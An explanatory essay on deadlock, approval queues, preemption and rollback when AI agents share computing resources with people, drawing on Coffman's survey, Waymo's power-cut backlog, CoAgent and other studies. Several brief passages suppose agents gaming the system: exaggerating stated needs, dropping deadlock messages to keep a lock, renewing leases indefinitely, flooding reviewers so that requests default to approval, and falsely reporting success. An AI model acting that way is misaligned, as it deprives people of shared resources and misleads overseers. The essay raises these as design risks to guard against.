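The University of Virginia lecturer knows of no use of the banker's algorithm "or any related approach" in modern software. Tanenbaum calls it "essentially useless" in practice, mainly because a process's maximum needs are rarely known. When Dijkstra published the later proof, he said it did not reflect renewed interest in the algorithm as a way of scheduling work.

Factory researchers have shown more interest. In *Efficient implementations of Banker's algorithm for deadlock avoidance in flexible manufacturing systems* (1997), Reveliotis and Lawley said that others in the field had dismissed the algorithm as too conservative, and they offered a modified version. *The application and evaluation of Banker's algorithm for deadlock-free buffer space allocation* (1998) applied it to buffers, the spaces where parts wait between machines. The method suits a factory better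 than an office full of agents, because each part's route through the machines is usually known in advance. These papers show that the algorithm can be adapted, but they are not evidence that factories adopted it.

The servers that run language models are a closer match in current software. A server keeps working memory for each request, and this memory grows with every token of the answer. *Robust KV Cache Management for LLM Serving under Output Token Length Uncertainty* (2026) puts the growth at about 2.5 MB per token for a model with 70 billion parameters, so an answer of 2,000 tokens needs about 5 GB. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, and if memory runs out, the server may have to evict a request and later repeat some of the work.

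According to xLLM's *Zero Evict Scheduler*, the documentation for one such server, the software can simulate future rounds of work to check whether it can run a request without evicting others. The operator sets a maximum number of tokens for each request. Like Dijkstra's algorithm, this method checks a possible future against a stated maximum before committing memory, though the two aren't exactly the same. NVIDIA's *Useful Runtime Flags* describes a similar choice for the company's server. The default policy is GUARANTEED_NO_EVICT, and an alternative packs in as many requests as possible at the risk of pausing some. The Virginia course is probably right about the exact algorithm but too sweeping about related approaches.

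Avoidance is easier on these servers than among agents. The operator sets the maximum, so requests cannot inflate it. A request also cannot hold memory after it finishes.

Even there, a cruder rule that needs no forecast for individual requests may work well. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) simulated a server that accepted every request for which it had memory at that moment. As the answers grew, memory repeatedly ran out, forcing evictions. Admitting at most five new requests per round ended the evictions, cut the average delay by 18.9% and increased completed work by 28.3%. However, the researchers chose five by testing every limit from one to ten on that workload, and a different mix of requests might need a different limit.

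### A reserve for people

The simplest way to protect people would be to reserve enough of the resource for them and let the agents share the rest. This is a quota for a group of claimants. In the example, the company would reserve ten nodes for the team and leave two for the agents.

The table compares this reserve with the other two rules while the team is using five nodes and may still need ten.

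| Rule | Most nodes the agents can hold | Nodes left idle | What the team must trust the agents to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit only if the maxima fit together | 0 | 7 | Nothing |
| Banker's algorithm | 6 | 1 | A must finish and return its nodes |
| Reserve of ten for the team | 2 | 5 | Nothing |

The banker's algorithm puts four more nodes to use than the reserve does, but A must return that many before the team can be sure of reaching ten. The algorithm uses capacity better only because it relies on A returning nodes. This may be worthwhile if A has a record of finishing and returning its nodes. Otherwise, the reserve is safer and simpler, provided that the agents cannot bypass it.

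A reserve also requires much less forecasting, because the company has to estimate only the needs of its own team, whose members it can ask, rather than those of every agent. The disadvantage for agents A and B is that they have only two nodes between them, so neither can be sure of finishing until the team does.

A much smaller reserve can still be useful. According to UCLA, operating systems commonly keep the last 10% of a resource for emergencies or administrators. It gives the example of a computer that has run out of memory and needs a little more to move programs out of the way. One node in 12 would not let the team finish its work, but it might let an administrator log in and stop a runaway job. A company could keep that node free at all times and adjust the larger reserve to the team's working hours.

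Sharing one reserve among several people also wastes less than giving each person a separate margin. *Mitigating KV Cache Competition to Enhance User Experience in LLM Inference* (2025) applies this idea to a model server, where any request that runs short of memory can draw on a common reserve. The same approach would suit a company with several human teams whose needs rarely peak at the same time.

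The company would have to decide who may use the reserve. If an engineer asks an agent to run the team's tests, the agent might reasonably use the team's nodes. But most agents are working for somebody, and if all of them qualified, the reserve would no longer protect anyone. One solution is to let people lend nodes from their own share to a particular agent for a limited time.

A reserve also doesn't help with a single lock, which can't be split, although the company can set aside hours for people to use it. Nor does it stop the agents from deadlocking over their own share. People would then still have nodes to work on, but anyone waiting for an agent's results would be stuck too. For most shared machines, a reserve for people and a fixed order for requesting everything else seem a better starting point than the banker's algorithm, because neither depends on what an agent says it will need.

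## Detecting a circular wait, including one that runs through a person

In practice, neither a reserve for people nor a fixed order prevents every deadlock, so a company that shares machines with agents also has to detect deadlocks when they happen. Detection requires an accurate record of who holds what and who is waiting for whom. Software can easily keep that record for locks and servers, but waits for a person's decision often go unrecorded.

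### The 1971 search

If there is one unit of each resource, a program can update the graph of waits at every request, allocation and release, and look for a loop. With interchangeable units a loop does not prove a deadlock, so Coffman and colleagues give a fuller search. It resembles the banker's algorithm, but it uses what each claimant is requesting now instead of the most it might ever need:

1. Note what is free, and cross off every claimant that holds nothing.
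2. Look for a remaining claimant whose request is no more than what is free.
3. Assume that this claimant finishes, add everything it holds to what is free, and cross it off.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no remaining claimant qualifies. Any claimants still on the list are deadlocked.

Suppose a company has four computing nodes and two reviewers, all of them in use. Each pair of numbers gives nodes first, then reviewers.

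| Claimant | Holds | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Human team | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Agent X | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Agent Y | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

There is no deadlock, even though the team and X form a loop in which the team has nodes and wants a reviewer, while X has a reviewer and wants a node. No nodes or reviewers are free, but Y needs nothing more, so it can finish and return a node and a reviewer. The team can then take the reviewer and finish, which leaves three nodes and one reviewer free. X needs only one node, so it can finish too.

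Suppose Y now requests one more node. Nothing is free and all three claimants are waiting for something, so the search cannot cross anyone off, and all three are deadlocked. A deadlock of this kind can begin only when a claimant starts to wait, so the system needs to run the search only then. The search takes about as much work as the banker's check, but Coffman and colleagues also report a faster version that sorts the requests by size, and its work grows only in proportion to the number of claimants.

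The search optimistically assumed that Y would finish, because Y had not yet asked for anything else. A finding of no deadlock therefore applies only to the present moment. The search also goes wrong if Y never finishes, as an agent with an open-ended instruction might not. And because the first step crosses off anyone who holds nothing, a second team that held nothing while waiting for a node would not appear on the list of deadlocked claimants, though it would wait just as long.

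Detection has one advantage over avoidance when claimants have goals. It relies on what an agent holds and has requested, which the system can record itself, rather than on the agent's account of what it may need later, which the agent can exaggerate.

### When nobody has the whole graph

Different programs may manage the nodes, the database and the reviewers' calendar, and each has a record of only its own queue. Suppose agent A is waiting for a database lock that B holds, B is waiting for a server that C holds, and C is waiting for a file that A holds. None of the three programs managing these resources has enough information to find the loop.

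The usual solution is *edge-chasing*. When A starts to wait, the database program sends B a short message with A's name on it. If B were not waiting for anything, the message would stop there. But B is waiting, so the server program forwards the message to C, and the file program forwards it from C to A. A message that returns to the claimant it names has travelled round a loop, so the programs can find the loop without assembling the whole graph.

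If a claimant will accept either of two reviewers, a message that returns by one path does not prove a deadlock, because the other reviewer may soon be free. The programs then have to follow every path and report a deadlock only if none leads to a claimant that can still proceed.

The software that manages the resources should forward the messages, because an agent could drop them to keep its lock.

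Late reports can cause false alarms. Suppose Y is waiting for a lock that X holds. X releases it, Y takes it, and X then requests a server that Y has. If a monitor receives the report of X's new wait before the report that Y's wait is over, its record will wrongly show the two waiting for each other. The remedy is to check again that the same requests are still outstanding, since a real deadlock among ordinary programs lasts until someone breaks it. An agent may meanwhile have found a way to do without the resource, which is another reason to check just before taking anything away from anyone.

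The crudest detector is a *timeout*, which treats any wait beyond a set length as a deadlock. Suppose one wait in 1,000 is part of a deadlock, and 5% of ordinary waits last more than ten minutes. For every 1,000 waits, a ten-minute limit will flag the deadlocked one and about 50 ordinary ones. A longer limit reduces the false alarms but leaves the deadlocked claimants stuck for longer. Choosing a limit is harder with agents because their working times vary so much. But a timeout catches waits that nobody recorded, which no graph can do. It seems best for a timeout to trigger an investigation before a cancellation.

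### Loops among language-model agents

*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a check for circular waits into a system where one language model plans for several game characters. In a single call, the model writes a list of actions for each character, and the characters work through their lists at their own pace. A list can include waits, which hold a character until another has started or finished a step, or until something in the game changes. These waits have a fixed format, so a program can check them, which it could not reliably do with a sentence such as "attack after your teammate arrives".

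Before the program records that character 1 is waiting for character 2, it checks whether character 2 is already waiting for character 1, directly or through others. If so, the new wait would close a loop, and the model writes a new plan. In practice each character waits for at most one other, so the program only has to follow one chain of waits, which is fast enough to do on every frame of the game. In one episode of *Overcooked*, a cooking game, the plan sent two cooks through the same square, and each waited for the other. The revised plan had one of them go first.

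SyncPlan completed 96.1% of tasks in the standard kitchen, against 91.3% for the best rival based on a language model. In *Honor of Kings*, a faster team game, it completed 86.3%, against 68.7% for the best rival in the main comparison. These results don't show how much the loop check contributed, because every version that You and colleagues tested kept it, including those without the component that judges when a plan is out of date.

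The check also covers only waits for other characters. Suppose one cook is waiting for a pot of soup to be ready, and the cook who should fill the pot is waiting for the first cook to move. They are deadlocked, but the check misses it because the graph has no arrow for the wait on the pot. You et al. leave such cases to the component that judges plans or to the time limit. In training, the model receives a penalty of 1.0 for a detected deadlock but only misses the reward for success after a timeout, so training discourages these loops less than the ones the graph can detect.

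SyncPlan can break a loop easily because one model wrote all the plans and can rewrite them. In a company, those waiting in a loop usually answer to different people, so somebody also has to decide who gives way.

### Checking a workflow before it runs

Developers can check a fixed workflow for some faults before running it. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads workflows written in four common frameworks and turns each into a graph of steps. In the paper's example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to routine emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them, so routine emails silently stop at the draft stage. Testing would miss this unless someone tried a routine email, but the tool finds the dead end from the graph and prints the path to it.

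The tool checks for six structural problems: dead ends, exits that no path reaches, loops with no way out, wrongly labelled branches, tool steps that name no tool, and workflows without a human step. A stricter version of the last check deletes every human step from the graph and tests whether a path to a sensitive tool remains. If one does, the agent can reach that sensitive tool without approval.

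Xavier and colleagues tried the checks on 18 workflows of their own, in which they had deliberately planted faults. Five had structural faults and ten had no human step, but counts of planted faults don't measure how common such faults are in real use. For one framework, the tool identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would miss a step called "manager approval".

In Chen and colleagues' collection of real bug reports, about three-quarters of the faults depended on how a step behaves and did not appear in the workflow's layout. Some involved human checkpoints that came in the wrong order, or before any agent had produced work to approve.

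Agentproof's six checks also don't cover which resources an agent is holding. A workflow that locks the orders table, waits for a manager's approval and then makes its change will pass all six. A company that adds human steps to satisfy the tool may therefore create new opportunities for deadlock. The deletion trick could detect this problem by removing every step that releases the lock, then testing whether a path remains from the step that takes the lock to a step that waits for a person. If a path remains, the agent can reach the approval step while still holding the lock.

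### An approval as a resource

In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Richard Holt distinguished *reusable* resources from *consumable* ones. A reusable resource, such as a lock or a server, exists in a fixed quantity, and claimants return it after use. A consumable resource, such as a message, does not exist until somebody produces it, and whoever receives it uses it up. Human review involves both. A reviewer's time is reusable, because the reviewer moves on to the next request. The approval is consumable, because the reviewer must produce it before the agent can proceed, and it normally covers only one action.

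Suppose an agent has locked the orders table and is waiting for a manager to approve the table's new layout. The manager wants to check some recent orders first, but the query is waiting for the lock. The agent and the manager are waiting for each other, so neither can continue.

The 1971 search would miss this deadlock. The manager holds nothing that the system counts, so the first step crosses the manager off. The agent isn't requesting any listed resource, so it appears able to finish. The database's loop check would miss the deadlock too, because the database records only that the manager is waiting for the agent. It has no record that the agent is also waiting for the manager, because the agent's message is sitting unread in the manager's inbox.

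To find such loops, the system has to record each approval request as a wait, along with everyone who could answer it. It also has to keep people on the list while someone is waiting for their answer, even if they hold nothing. The search can then run on the assumption that anyone able to work will answer every request addressed to them. A refusal counts as an answer because it also ends the wait. In the example, the manager can't work without the lock and the agent can't finish without an answer, so both stay on the list. If a second manager could approve the change without looking at the table, the search would cross off that manager, then the agent, then the first manager, and there would be no deadlock.

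Unlike a program, the manager can end the deadlock by approving the change without checking the orders, but that defeats the purpose of asking. A manager who doesn't know that the agent is holding the lock may see only a slow database and an agent pressing for approval, and may well approve the change unchecked. Giving reviewers a read-only copy of whatever they have to check would often prevent the deadlock.

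### When the reviewers fall behind

An approval queue can hold everyone up without any loop. Suppose 40 agents each make three requests an hour and each request takes a reviewer two minutes. The number of reviewers this work keeps busy is

40 × 3 × 2/60 = 4

Three reviewers can answer 90 of the 120 requests that arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by 30 an hour. After an eight-hour day it is 240, and a new request at the back of the queue will wait two hours and 40 minutes. Even four reviewers are too few in practice, because requests arrive unevenly and the reviewers can't make up idle time. With five, the standard formula for random arrivals and handling times gives an average wait of about a minute.

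The backlog keeps growing only if agents move on to other work and keep making requests. If each agent stops until it has an answer, the queue levels off. Suppose an agent works for 18 minutes between an answer and its next request. With three reviewers, each agent then gets an answer about every 27 minutes instead of every 20. On average, ten agents are in the queue and three are with a reviewer. The queue looks short and stable, but a third of the agents are idle, and each is stopped for almost nine minutes per request instead of two. If agents hold locks while they wait, everyone who needs those locks waits too, and deadlocks become more likely.

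Adding reviewers will clear an overloaded queue but will not break a circular wait, unless a new reviewer can answer without the locked resource. A timeout can occur in either case, so it does not show which problem is present. The quickest way to tell is to ask whether the reviewers are waiting for something.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo robotaxis blocked streets, and some stopped in the middle of intersections (Fortune, 2025).

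Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's first explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion.

California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, asked Waymo for details. Waymo (2026) confirmed that a car waits until a helper answers, and that some cars had stood at dark intersections for this reason. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service about 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.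 Waymo added that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

The city's account is more serious. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. First responders recorded at least four incidents in which they moved stalled cars, while Waymo knew of two. The city concedes that its records cannot fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

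The commission obtained these figures through its questions, but the explanation of the cause still comes mainly from Waymo. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may have lost all contact with the helpers.

On Waymo's account, this was an overloaded approval queue. The cars were waiting for helpers, but the helpers were not waiting for the cars, so there was no circular wait. The overload affected other road users because the cars held a piece of road while they waited. In a post on remote assistance, Waymo (2026) said that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide in February, for a fleet of 3,000. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies a US senator questioned disclosed how often helpers step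 in, so outsiders cannot work out the load. But if each answer took a minute, 70 helpers could give 4,200 an hour, and 829 cars asking five times an hour each would need almost all of them.

There may also have been some true loops. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have had to free particular cars first. A ring of blocked cars would be a deadlock, as in the traffic example of 1971, but a line of cars behind one that needs an answer is not, because the front car can leave once it has the answer. The order of answers matters even without a ring, because helpers who take requests as they arrive may tell a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. A wait-for graph would show them which car to answer first.

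### Asking without blocking everyone else

The main remedies for approval queues work on different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Effect on a loop | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Release before asking | Prevents it | None, or makes it longer |
| Safe default after a time limit | Ends it, after a delay | Removes the oldest requests |
| Grouped requests | None | Makes it shorter |

If an agent releases the orders table before it asks for approval, it can't block the manager who has to approve the request. The table may change in the meantime, so the approval should specify the version it covers, and the agent should ask again if that version is out of date. If one approval in ten goes stale, the 40 agents will make about 133 requests an hour instead of 120, which is enough work for 4.4 reviewers. A robotaxi can release the road only by pulling over, which is possible before an intersection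 but not in the middle of one. Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park.

A default ends any wait, even one that nobody recorded, but somebody has to decide which default is safe. For a change to the orders table, the safe default is to refuse and release the lock. For a car in an intersection, standing still is not safe, and going ahead may not be either if the car had a good reason to ask. Defaults also apply when the review queue is overloaded. With three reviewers and 120 requests an hour, about one request in four would never reach a person. Defaulting to approval would give an agent an incentive to ask when the reviewers were busiest, or to keep them busy with other requests, while defaulting to refusal would not.

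Grouping helps when many requests raise the same question. If a reviewer can deal with four similar requests together in five minutes instead of eight, the 40 agents need only 2.5 reviewers. Agents may have to wait for a group to fill, so they should release what they hold first. Waymo adopted a form of grouping after the power cut. It can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context it needs and reduces individual requests. It also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so staff can act before the backlog builds. Grouping also spreads mistakes, since one wrong mark on the map would affect every car in the region.

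## Taking a resource back without ending the task

If a system detects a deadlock and no claimant gives way voluntarily, the system has to take something from one of them. It can end a claimant's whole task, which frees everything the claimant held but also destroys work unrelated to the conflict. Or it can preempt a single resource, which means taking only that resource and letting the task resume later. If an agent has locked a company's orders table to change its layout and a developer needs the lock, ending the agent's task may waste hours of work on the new layout, while taking only the lock may waste a few minutes.

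Coffman and colleagues describe ways to recover from deadlock by aborting tasks or by taking resources back. The system can abort every deadlocked task, abort them one at a time until the rest can proceed, or look for the smallest group to abort. It can also look for the set of resources it can take back with the least disruption.

### The cheapest set of resources

This last method needs a price for taking one unit of each type of resource. The survey multiplies the price by the shortfall, which is the number of units by which a claimant's request exceeds what is free:

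cost = Σ cⱼ × max(0, qⱼ − vⱼ)

For each resource type j, cⱼ is the penalty for taking one unit, qⱼ is the number of units requested and vⱼ is the number free. A search program finds the set of removals that ends the deadlock with the lowest total penalty. It saves time by abandoning any combination whose penalty already exceeds that of the best set found so far.

In the earlier deadlock over four computing nodes and two reviewers, the human team held two nodes and needed a reviewer, while agents X and Y each held one node and one reviewer and needed another node. Suppose taking away a node causes 1 unit of disruption and taking away a reviewer causes 5, because the next reviewer would have to start reading from the beginning.

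The system could take X's reviewer and give it to the team, at a cost of 5, or take one node from the team and lend it to X, at a cost of 1. With the loan, X finishes and returns two nodes and a reviewer. The team then gets its node back along with the reviewer, Y gets its second node, and no task has been ended.

Taking Y's node instead would also cost 1, because the cost depends only on the type of resource. Yet the team's job may have been running for six hours and Y's for five minutes. Coffman and colleagues therefore recommend that the cost reflect how long a task has been in progress, and perhaps its priority.

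How long a task has been running is only a rough guide to what a claimant would lose if interrupted. If the team's job saves its results every ten minutes, the team loses at most ten minutes of work to an interruption, however long the job has been running. A better estimate would count the work since the last save, plus the time it takes to stop and restart. Priority measures how much the delay matters to whoever is waiting for the result, and a rule based on age or rank can settle ties.

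Assigning a penalty to each removal also makes the "no preemption" condition a matter of degree. The survey assigns a high penalty to removals that destroy input, output or finished calculations, so the search avoids them where possible.

### Saving an agent's place

To suspend a claimant and resume it later, the system has to save the state of the claimant's work and of its use of the resource. For an AI agent, that means the files and running programs on its machine, and its *context*, the text the model has read and written so far. The context is easy to copy, and software can save a whole virtual machine.

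Changes made while the agent is suspended are harder to deal with. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, point out that an agent treats a value it has read as current until it rereads the value or is told of a change. An agent suspended at noon and resumed at three will act on the orders table as it stood at noon. Whoever resumes it should therefore give it a list of changes or have it reread the table.

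Suspension is not enough if the agent has left the resource half changed. The system then needs *rollback*, which returns the agent's work to an earlier saved state. Suppose the agent starts at 10:00, studies the company's data for an hour, locks the orders table at 11:00 and loses the lock at 11:20. A full rollback to 10:00 wastes 80 minutes of work, while a partial rollback to just before the agent took the lock wastes only 20. Partial rollback works only if the system saved the agent's state just before the lock, so it makes sense to save before every lock.

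Saving takes time too. Suppose each save takes s minutes, the agent saves every T minutes, and someone preempts it once every M minutes on average. An interruption then wastes half an interval on average, so the share of time lost is roughly

s/T + T/(2M)

An agent loses the least time to saving and repeated work when the interval between saves is T = √(2sM), where s is the time a save takes and M is the average time between preemptions. If a save takes one minute and preemptions come every 200 minutes, the agent should save every 20 minutes. It then loses 5% of its time to saving and 5% to repeated work. If preemptions become four times as frequent, it should save every 10 minutes, and the total loss rises from 10% to 20% even when every task survives.

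A rollback must also deal with the agent's context. If the system restores the files but not the context, the agent will reason from changes that no longer exist. But an agent whose context is also rolled back won't know why it lost the lock, and may repeat the steps that led to the deadlock. Restoring the context and adding a short note about what happened and who has the lock now would address both problems.

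He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, describe a related error. An agent that has asked a database to place an order may record "order placed" before the database confirms it. If the database then rejects the change, the agent holds a false belief. In their design, the agent may update its beliefs only after the database issues a receipt, which the database saves together with the change.

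### Leases that expire

A *lease* lets a claimant hold a resource for a limited time. If the claimant doesn't renew the lease, the resource becomes free, and no one has to find the claimant or decide whether it is still working. Leases would have helped with the locks at Cursor, where agents didn't release a lock or failed while holding it.

A short lease interrupts slow work, and a long one keeps others waiting after an agent fails. If agents fail at random moments, a ten-minute lease leaves the resource stuck for five minutes on average. The simplest way to renew a lease is to have a small program do it at regular intervals, since the model may be busy reasoning. But these renewals show only that the program is running, not that the agent is making progress. An agent told to keep the orders table well organised could renew its lease for ever, so the company also needs to limit renewals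 when someone else is waiting.

A lease can also expire without the holder noticing. Suppose the agent's lease on the orders table runs out while the agent is reasoning. A developer takes a new lease and changes the table, and then the agent overwrites the developer's changes. To prevent this, the system can give each new lease a higher number than the last and have the database refuse any change that carries an old number. The database has to make this check because the agent is still acting as if its lease were valid.

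Permissions can lapse in the same way. He and Yu give the example of an agent that reads stock levels, a supplier's certificate, the company's spending policy and a manager's approval before it orders supplies. Any of these may change while the agent reasons. Even if the agent checks them again immediately before ordering, an approval could expire between the check and the order. Their method therefore first prevents all four from changing, then checks them, and keeps them fixed until the order has taken effect.

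During that final step, nobody can preempt what the agent relies on. In He and Yu's tests, the method added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each change and blocked every error they planted in 28 test sequences. An outside certifier might take much longer to respond than their test system did. Still, a similar rule would suit shared resources generally, letting others take a resource back while the agent reasons but not while it makes its final change.

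### Undoing changes to a live system

Rollback works when the system has an old copy to restore. If an agent has changed something live, such as a service that customers are using, the system instead needs *compensation*, an action that undoes the effect of an earlier one. For example, if an agent has raised the number of running copies of a service from three to five, the compensating action sets it back to three. Lyu and colleagues take the idea from *sagas*, a method for long database transactions that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987.

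An action can destroy the information needed to undo it. Once an agent has deleted a database, for example, nothing remains to rebuild it from. Lyu and colleagues therefore build each tool in three parts. The first saves whatever the undo step will need, such as a copy of the database. The second carries out the action, and the third can reverse it. The system keeps the saved material until the agent's work is final.

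Compensation doesn't undo every effect an action had before it was reversed. The two extra copies of the service cost money while they ran, and another agent may have planned its own work around them. That agent has to find out about the change, which is the problem CoAgent mainly addresses.

### Telling the agent what changed

CoAgent is software that sits between a group of agents and the system they share. To illustrate the problem, Lyu and colleagues describe two agents working on a live *Kubernetes* cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. Agent A has to find and repair every service running a faulty version. Agent B has to prepare a *canary*, a trial copy of one service that will later serve a small share of users.

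B reads the service's version before A repairs the service, so the canary copies the fault. A listed the services that needed repair before the canary existed, so it doesn't repair the canary. Both agents report success, and the faulty canary is left ready to serve real users. If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would not have had the fault. Giving the agents separate things to change would not have helped, because they were already changing different things. It is also impossible to give each agent its own copy of a live cluster.

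The researchers compared five methods on this case and nine other pairs of tasks, running each method ten times on each pair. Half of the pairs came from a simulated office and half from fault repair on a live cluster. The original tasks did not conflict, so the researchers wrote a second task to conflict with each one. A run counted as correct if it ended with the same result as having the agents work one after the other, in either order.

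| Method | Time in the canary case | Speed across all pairs (taking turns = 1) | Main drawback across all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 50.2 s | 1 | Nothing happens in parallel |
| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong result | about 1.5 | Only 13% of runs correct |
| Locking | 53.1 s | 1.04 | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Abort and retry | 63.7 s | 0.93 | 0.95 aborts per run; 1.83 times the tokens |
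| CoAgent | 32.8 s | 1.4 | Correctness about 5% lower; 1.15 times the tokens |

Under locking, an agent locks everything it reads or changes and keeps the locks until it finishes. Agents read widely when they start, so they soon hold many locks that let others read the locked items but not change them. In the canary case, B could not add the canary because A had locked the list of services, and A could not repair the service because B had locked the service. They deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The system chose B as the *victim*, the claimant that has to give up a resource. It undid all of B's work, cleared its context and restarted it. B then hit one of A's new locks and had to wait again. B spent about 21 seconds suspended.

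Abort and retry lets each agent work without locks, and the system checks whether anything the agent read has changed. B had begun by looking over the whole cluster, so all three of A's repairs counted as conflicts. B had to start again and discard about 32 seconds of work, although only one detail of it was wrong.

CoAgent instead notified B of the repair as soon as A made it, 15.7 seconds into the run. B reread the service's version, worked out that only the canary's version was affected, and corrected it with one command. The repair was complete 6.4 seconds after A's change, compared with about 29 seconds for abort and retry.

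The comparison put locking at a disadvantage. The system restarted each victim from the beginning, so the result reflects the work lost to full rollback as well as the overhead of locking. The researchers did not test partial rollback or a fixed order for taking locks. They also chose pairs of tasks that were bound to clash. When clashes are rare, abort and retry would seldom discard any work. The comparison used only two agents at a time, both running one inexpensive model, DeepSeek v4 Flash.

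### How a fixed order ends a livelock

Telling every agent about every change can cause a livelock. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent has to set x to half of y, and the other has to set y to half of x. If both values start at 16, each agent reads 16 and writes 8. Each then learns that the other's value has changed and corrects its own to 4, then 2, then 1, and so on. The agents never finish, even though neither has made a mistake.

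CoAgent prevents this by ranking the agents before they start and sending notices only from earlier agents to later ones. Suppose the agent that sets x comes first. It sets x to 8, receives no notice about y and stops. The other agent is notified that x is now 8, changes y to 4 and stops too. Running the agents one after the other in that order would have given the same result.

Three rules maintain the order:

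- **Reading.** An agent sees the changes of earlier agents but not those of later ones. If the agent that sets x is slow and reads y after the other has changed it, it still gets 16.
- **Writing.** Changes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent's change arrives late, the system undoes any later agent's change that stands in the way, makes the earlier one and then puts the later one back where it can. If the later change depended on what was there before, its agent may have to decide whether to try again.
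- **Notices.** If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has already read, the later one receives the new value and decides what to repair.

The rule about writing is a form of preemption in which the later agent temporarily loses its change but keeps running. Like numbering resources, the ranking prevents loops because corrections can only go in one direction. It also leaves all the repairs to later agents, so whoever sets the ranking decides who has the extra work.

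### What CoAgent takes for granted

Lyu and colleagues prove that every run ends as if the agents had taken turns in the chosen order, provided that three assumptions hold.

They assume that each agent would succeed on its own, and that each would have a suitable starting point whatever order the agents take turns in. These assumptions exclude agents with incompatible instructions, such as the three that conflicted over the language of one live program.

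The agents also have to follow the protocol by sending every action through an approved tool that declares what it reads and changes, and by reading each notice before they act again. The software can enforce much of this because it carries out the tool calls itself. But it can't track a person who logs in and repairs a service by hand, so agents get no notice of the repair. People who share the system have to use the same tools or accept that agents may act on old information.

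CoAgent limits agents to approved tools, whereas agents usually work through a general command line that can do almost anything. It includes a second agent, the ToolSmith, which builds new tools on request and can inspect the system but not change it. Over 71 fault-repair tasks, the ToolSmith built 25 tools. Twelve of them made changes, and all 12 had a working undo step. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with an ordinary command line, and they took 20% less time and cost 14% less. The researchers attribute the improvement to the list of tools, which reminded agents what to check. The tasks did not compete with each other, so the result shows that the restriction need not hurt ordinary work, but not how well agents handle conflicts.

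The most doubtful assumption is that an agent judges each notice correctly, ignoring changes that don't matter and repairing exactly the work that depended on those that do. In five of 100 runs, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. The researchers expect stronger models to do better, but a misjudged notice leaves the same kind of silent error as the faulty canary, and nothing else in the system will catch it. An agent that preferred to keep its own result rather than repair it would be even harder to deal with.

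CoAgent's speed looks worth having when one wrong result in 20 is acceptable or someone checks the result anyway, but taking turns is probably better for a company's payroll.

### Payments, sent mail and other final steps

Some actions have no undo step. Lyu and colleagues give sending mail outside the company and making a payment as examples. A refund may not include the fees, and a second email can correct the first but can't make the recipient forget it.

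CoAgent marks tools whose effects can't be undone, such as one that sends a payment, as unrecoverable. It doesn't run them until every earlier agent has finished, then signals the waiting agent to proceed. By then, no earlier agent can make a change that would require reversing the payment. The waiting can't form a loop, because later agents wait only for earlier ones. But the payment won't go out if an earlier agent never finishes.

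Coffman and colleagues say that the cost of preemption may have to count as infinite when it would destroy a task's progress. An irreversible action fits that description, so a search for the lowest-cost resources to preempt will take something from another claimant if it can. This fails when every claimant has already done something irreversible. Suppose one agent has paid for a museum visit, holds the payment service and needs the calendar, while another has paid for a tour, holds the calendar and needs the payment service for a second ticket. The system cannot roll either agent back to a point before its payment. It can only make one of them release its resource partway through, and the afternoon may no longer be free when that agent resumes.

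The safest arrangement is to put the irreversible step last. If a task has several such steps, the agent should obtain everything it needs for the rest of the task before taking the first of them. This applies the rule of asking for everything at once only to the end of the task, when the agent should know what it needs. Until it takes the first irreversible step, the agent can still roll back everything it has done.

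A delay can also make an action reversible for a while. If outgoing mail waits ten minutes before it leaves the company, the system can withdraw it during that time. However, every message then arrives ten minutes late, which matters little for a newsletter but might matter a great deal for a warning.

### Cutting power to data centres

People and AI systems both need electricity, and Texas has written rules for taking it back from data centres in an emergency. A power shortage is scarcity rather than deadlock, because someone has to go without no matter what order requests are met in. But the rules have to settle the same questions as any other preemption, including how much warning the holder gets and who bears the loss.

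The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in June 2025, gives the state's main grid operator, ERCOT, several ways to reduce demand:

| Who is affected | What can happen | When | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customers on the high-voltage network, connected after 2025 | The utility cuts their supply | During *firm load shed*, when utilities are making forced cuts | None specified |
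| New large sites whose backup generators can cover at least half their demand | They must run the generators or use less power | After ERCOT has used almost every service it can buy | None specified |
| New large users beside an existing power plant | Regulators may require them to use less power | During events that regulators define | Depends on the order |
| Volunteers that use at least 75 megawatts | They use less power until the emergency ends or they can safely return | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | Yes, through competitive bidding |

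The backup rule replaces one source of power with another, so the data centre's computers can continue their task while the grid gets its electricity back. The law doesn't allow a site to break emissions limits to do this.

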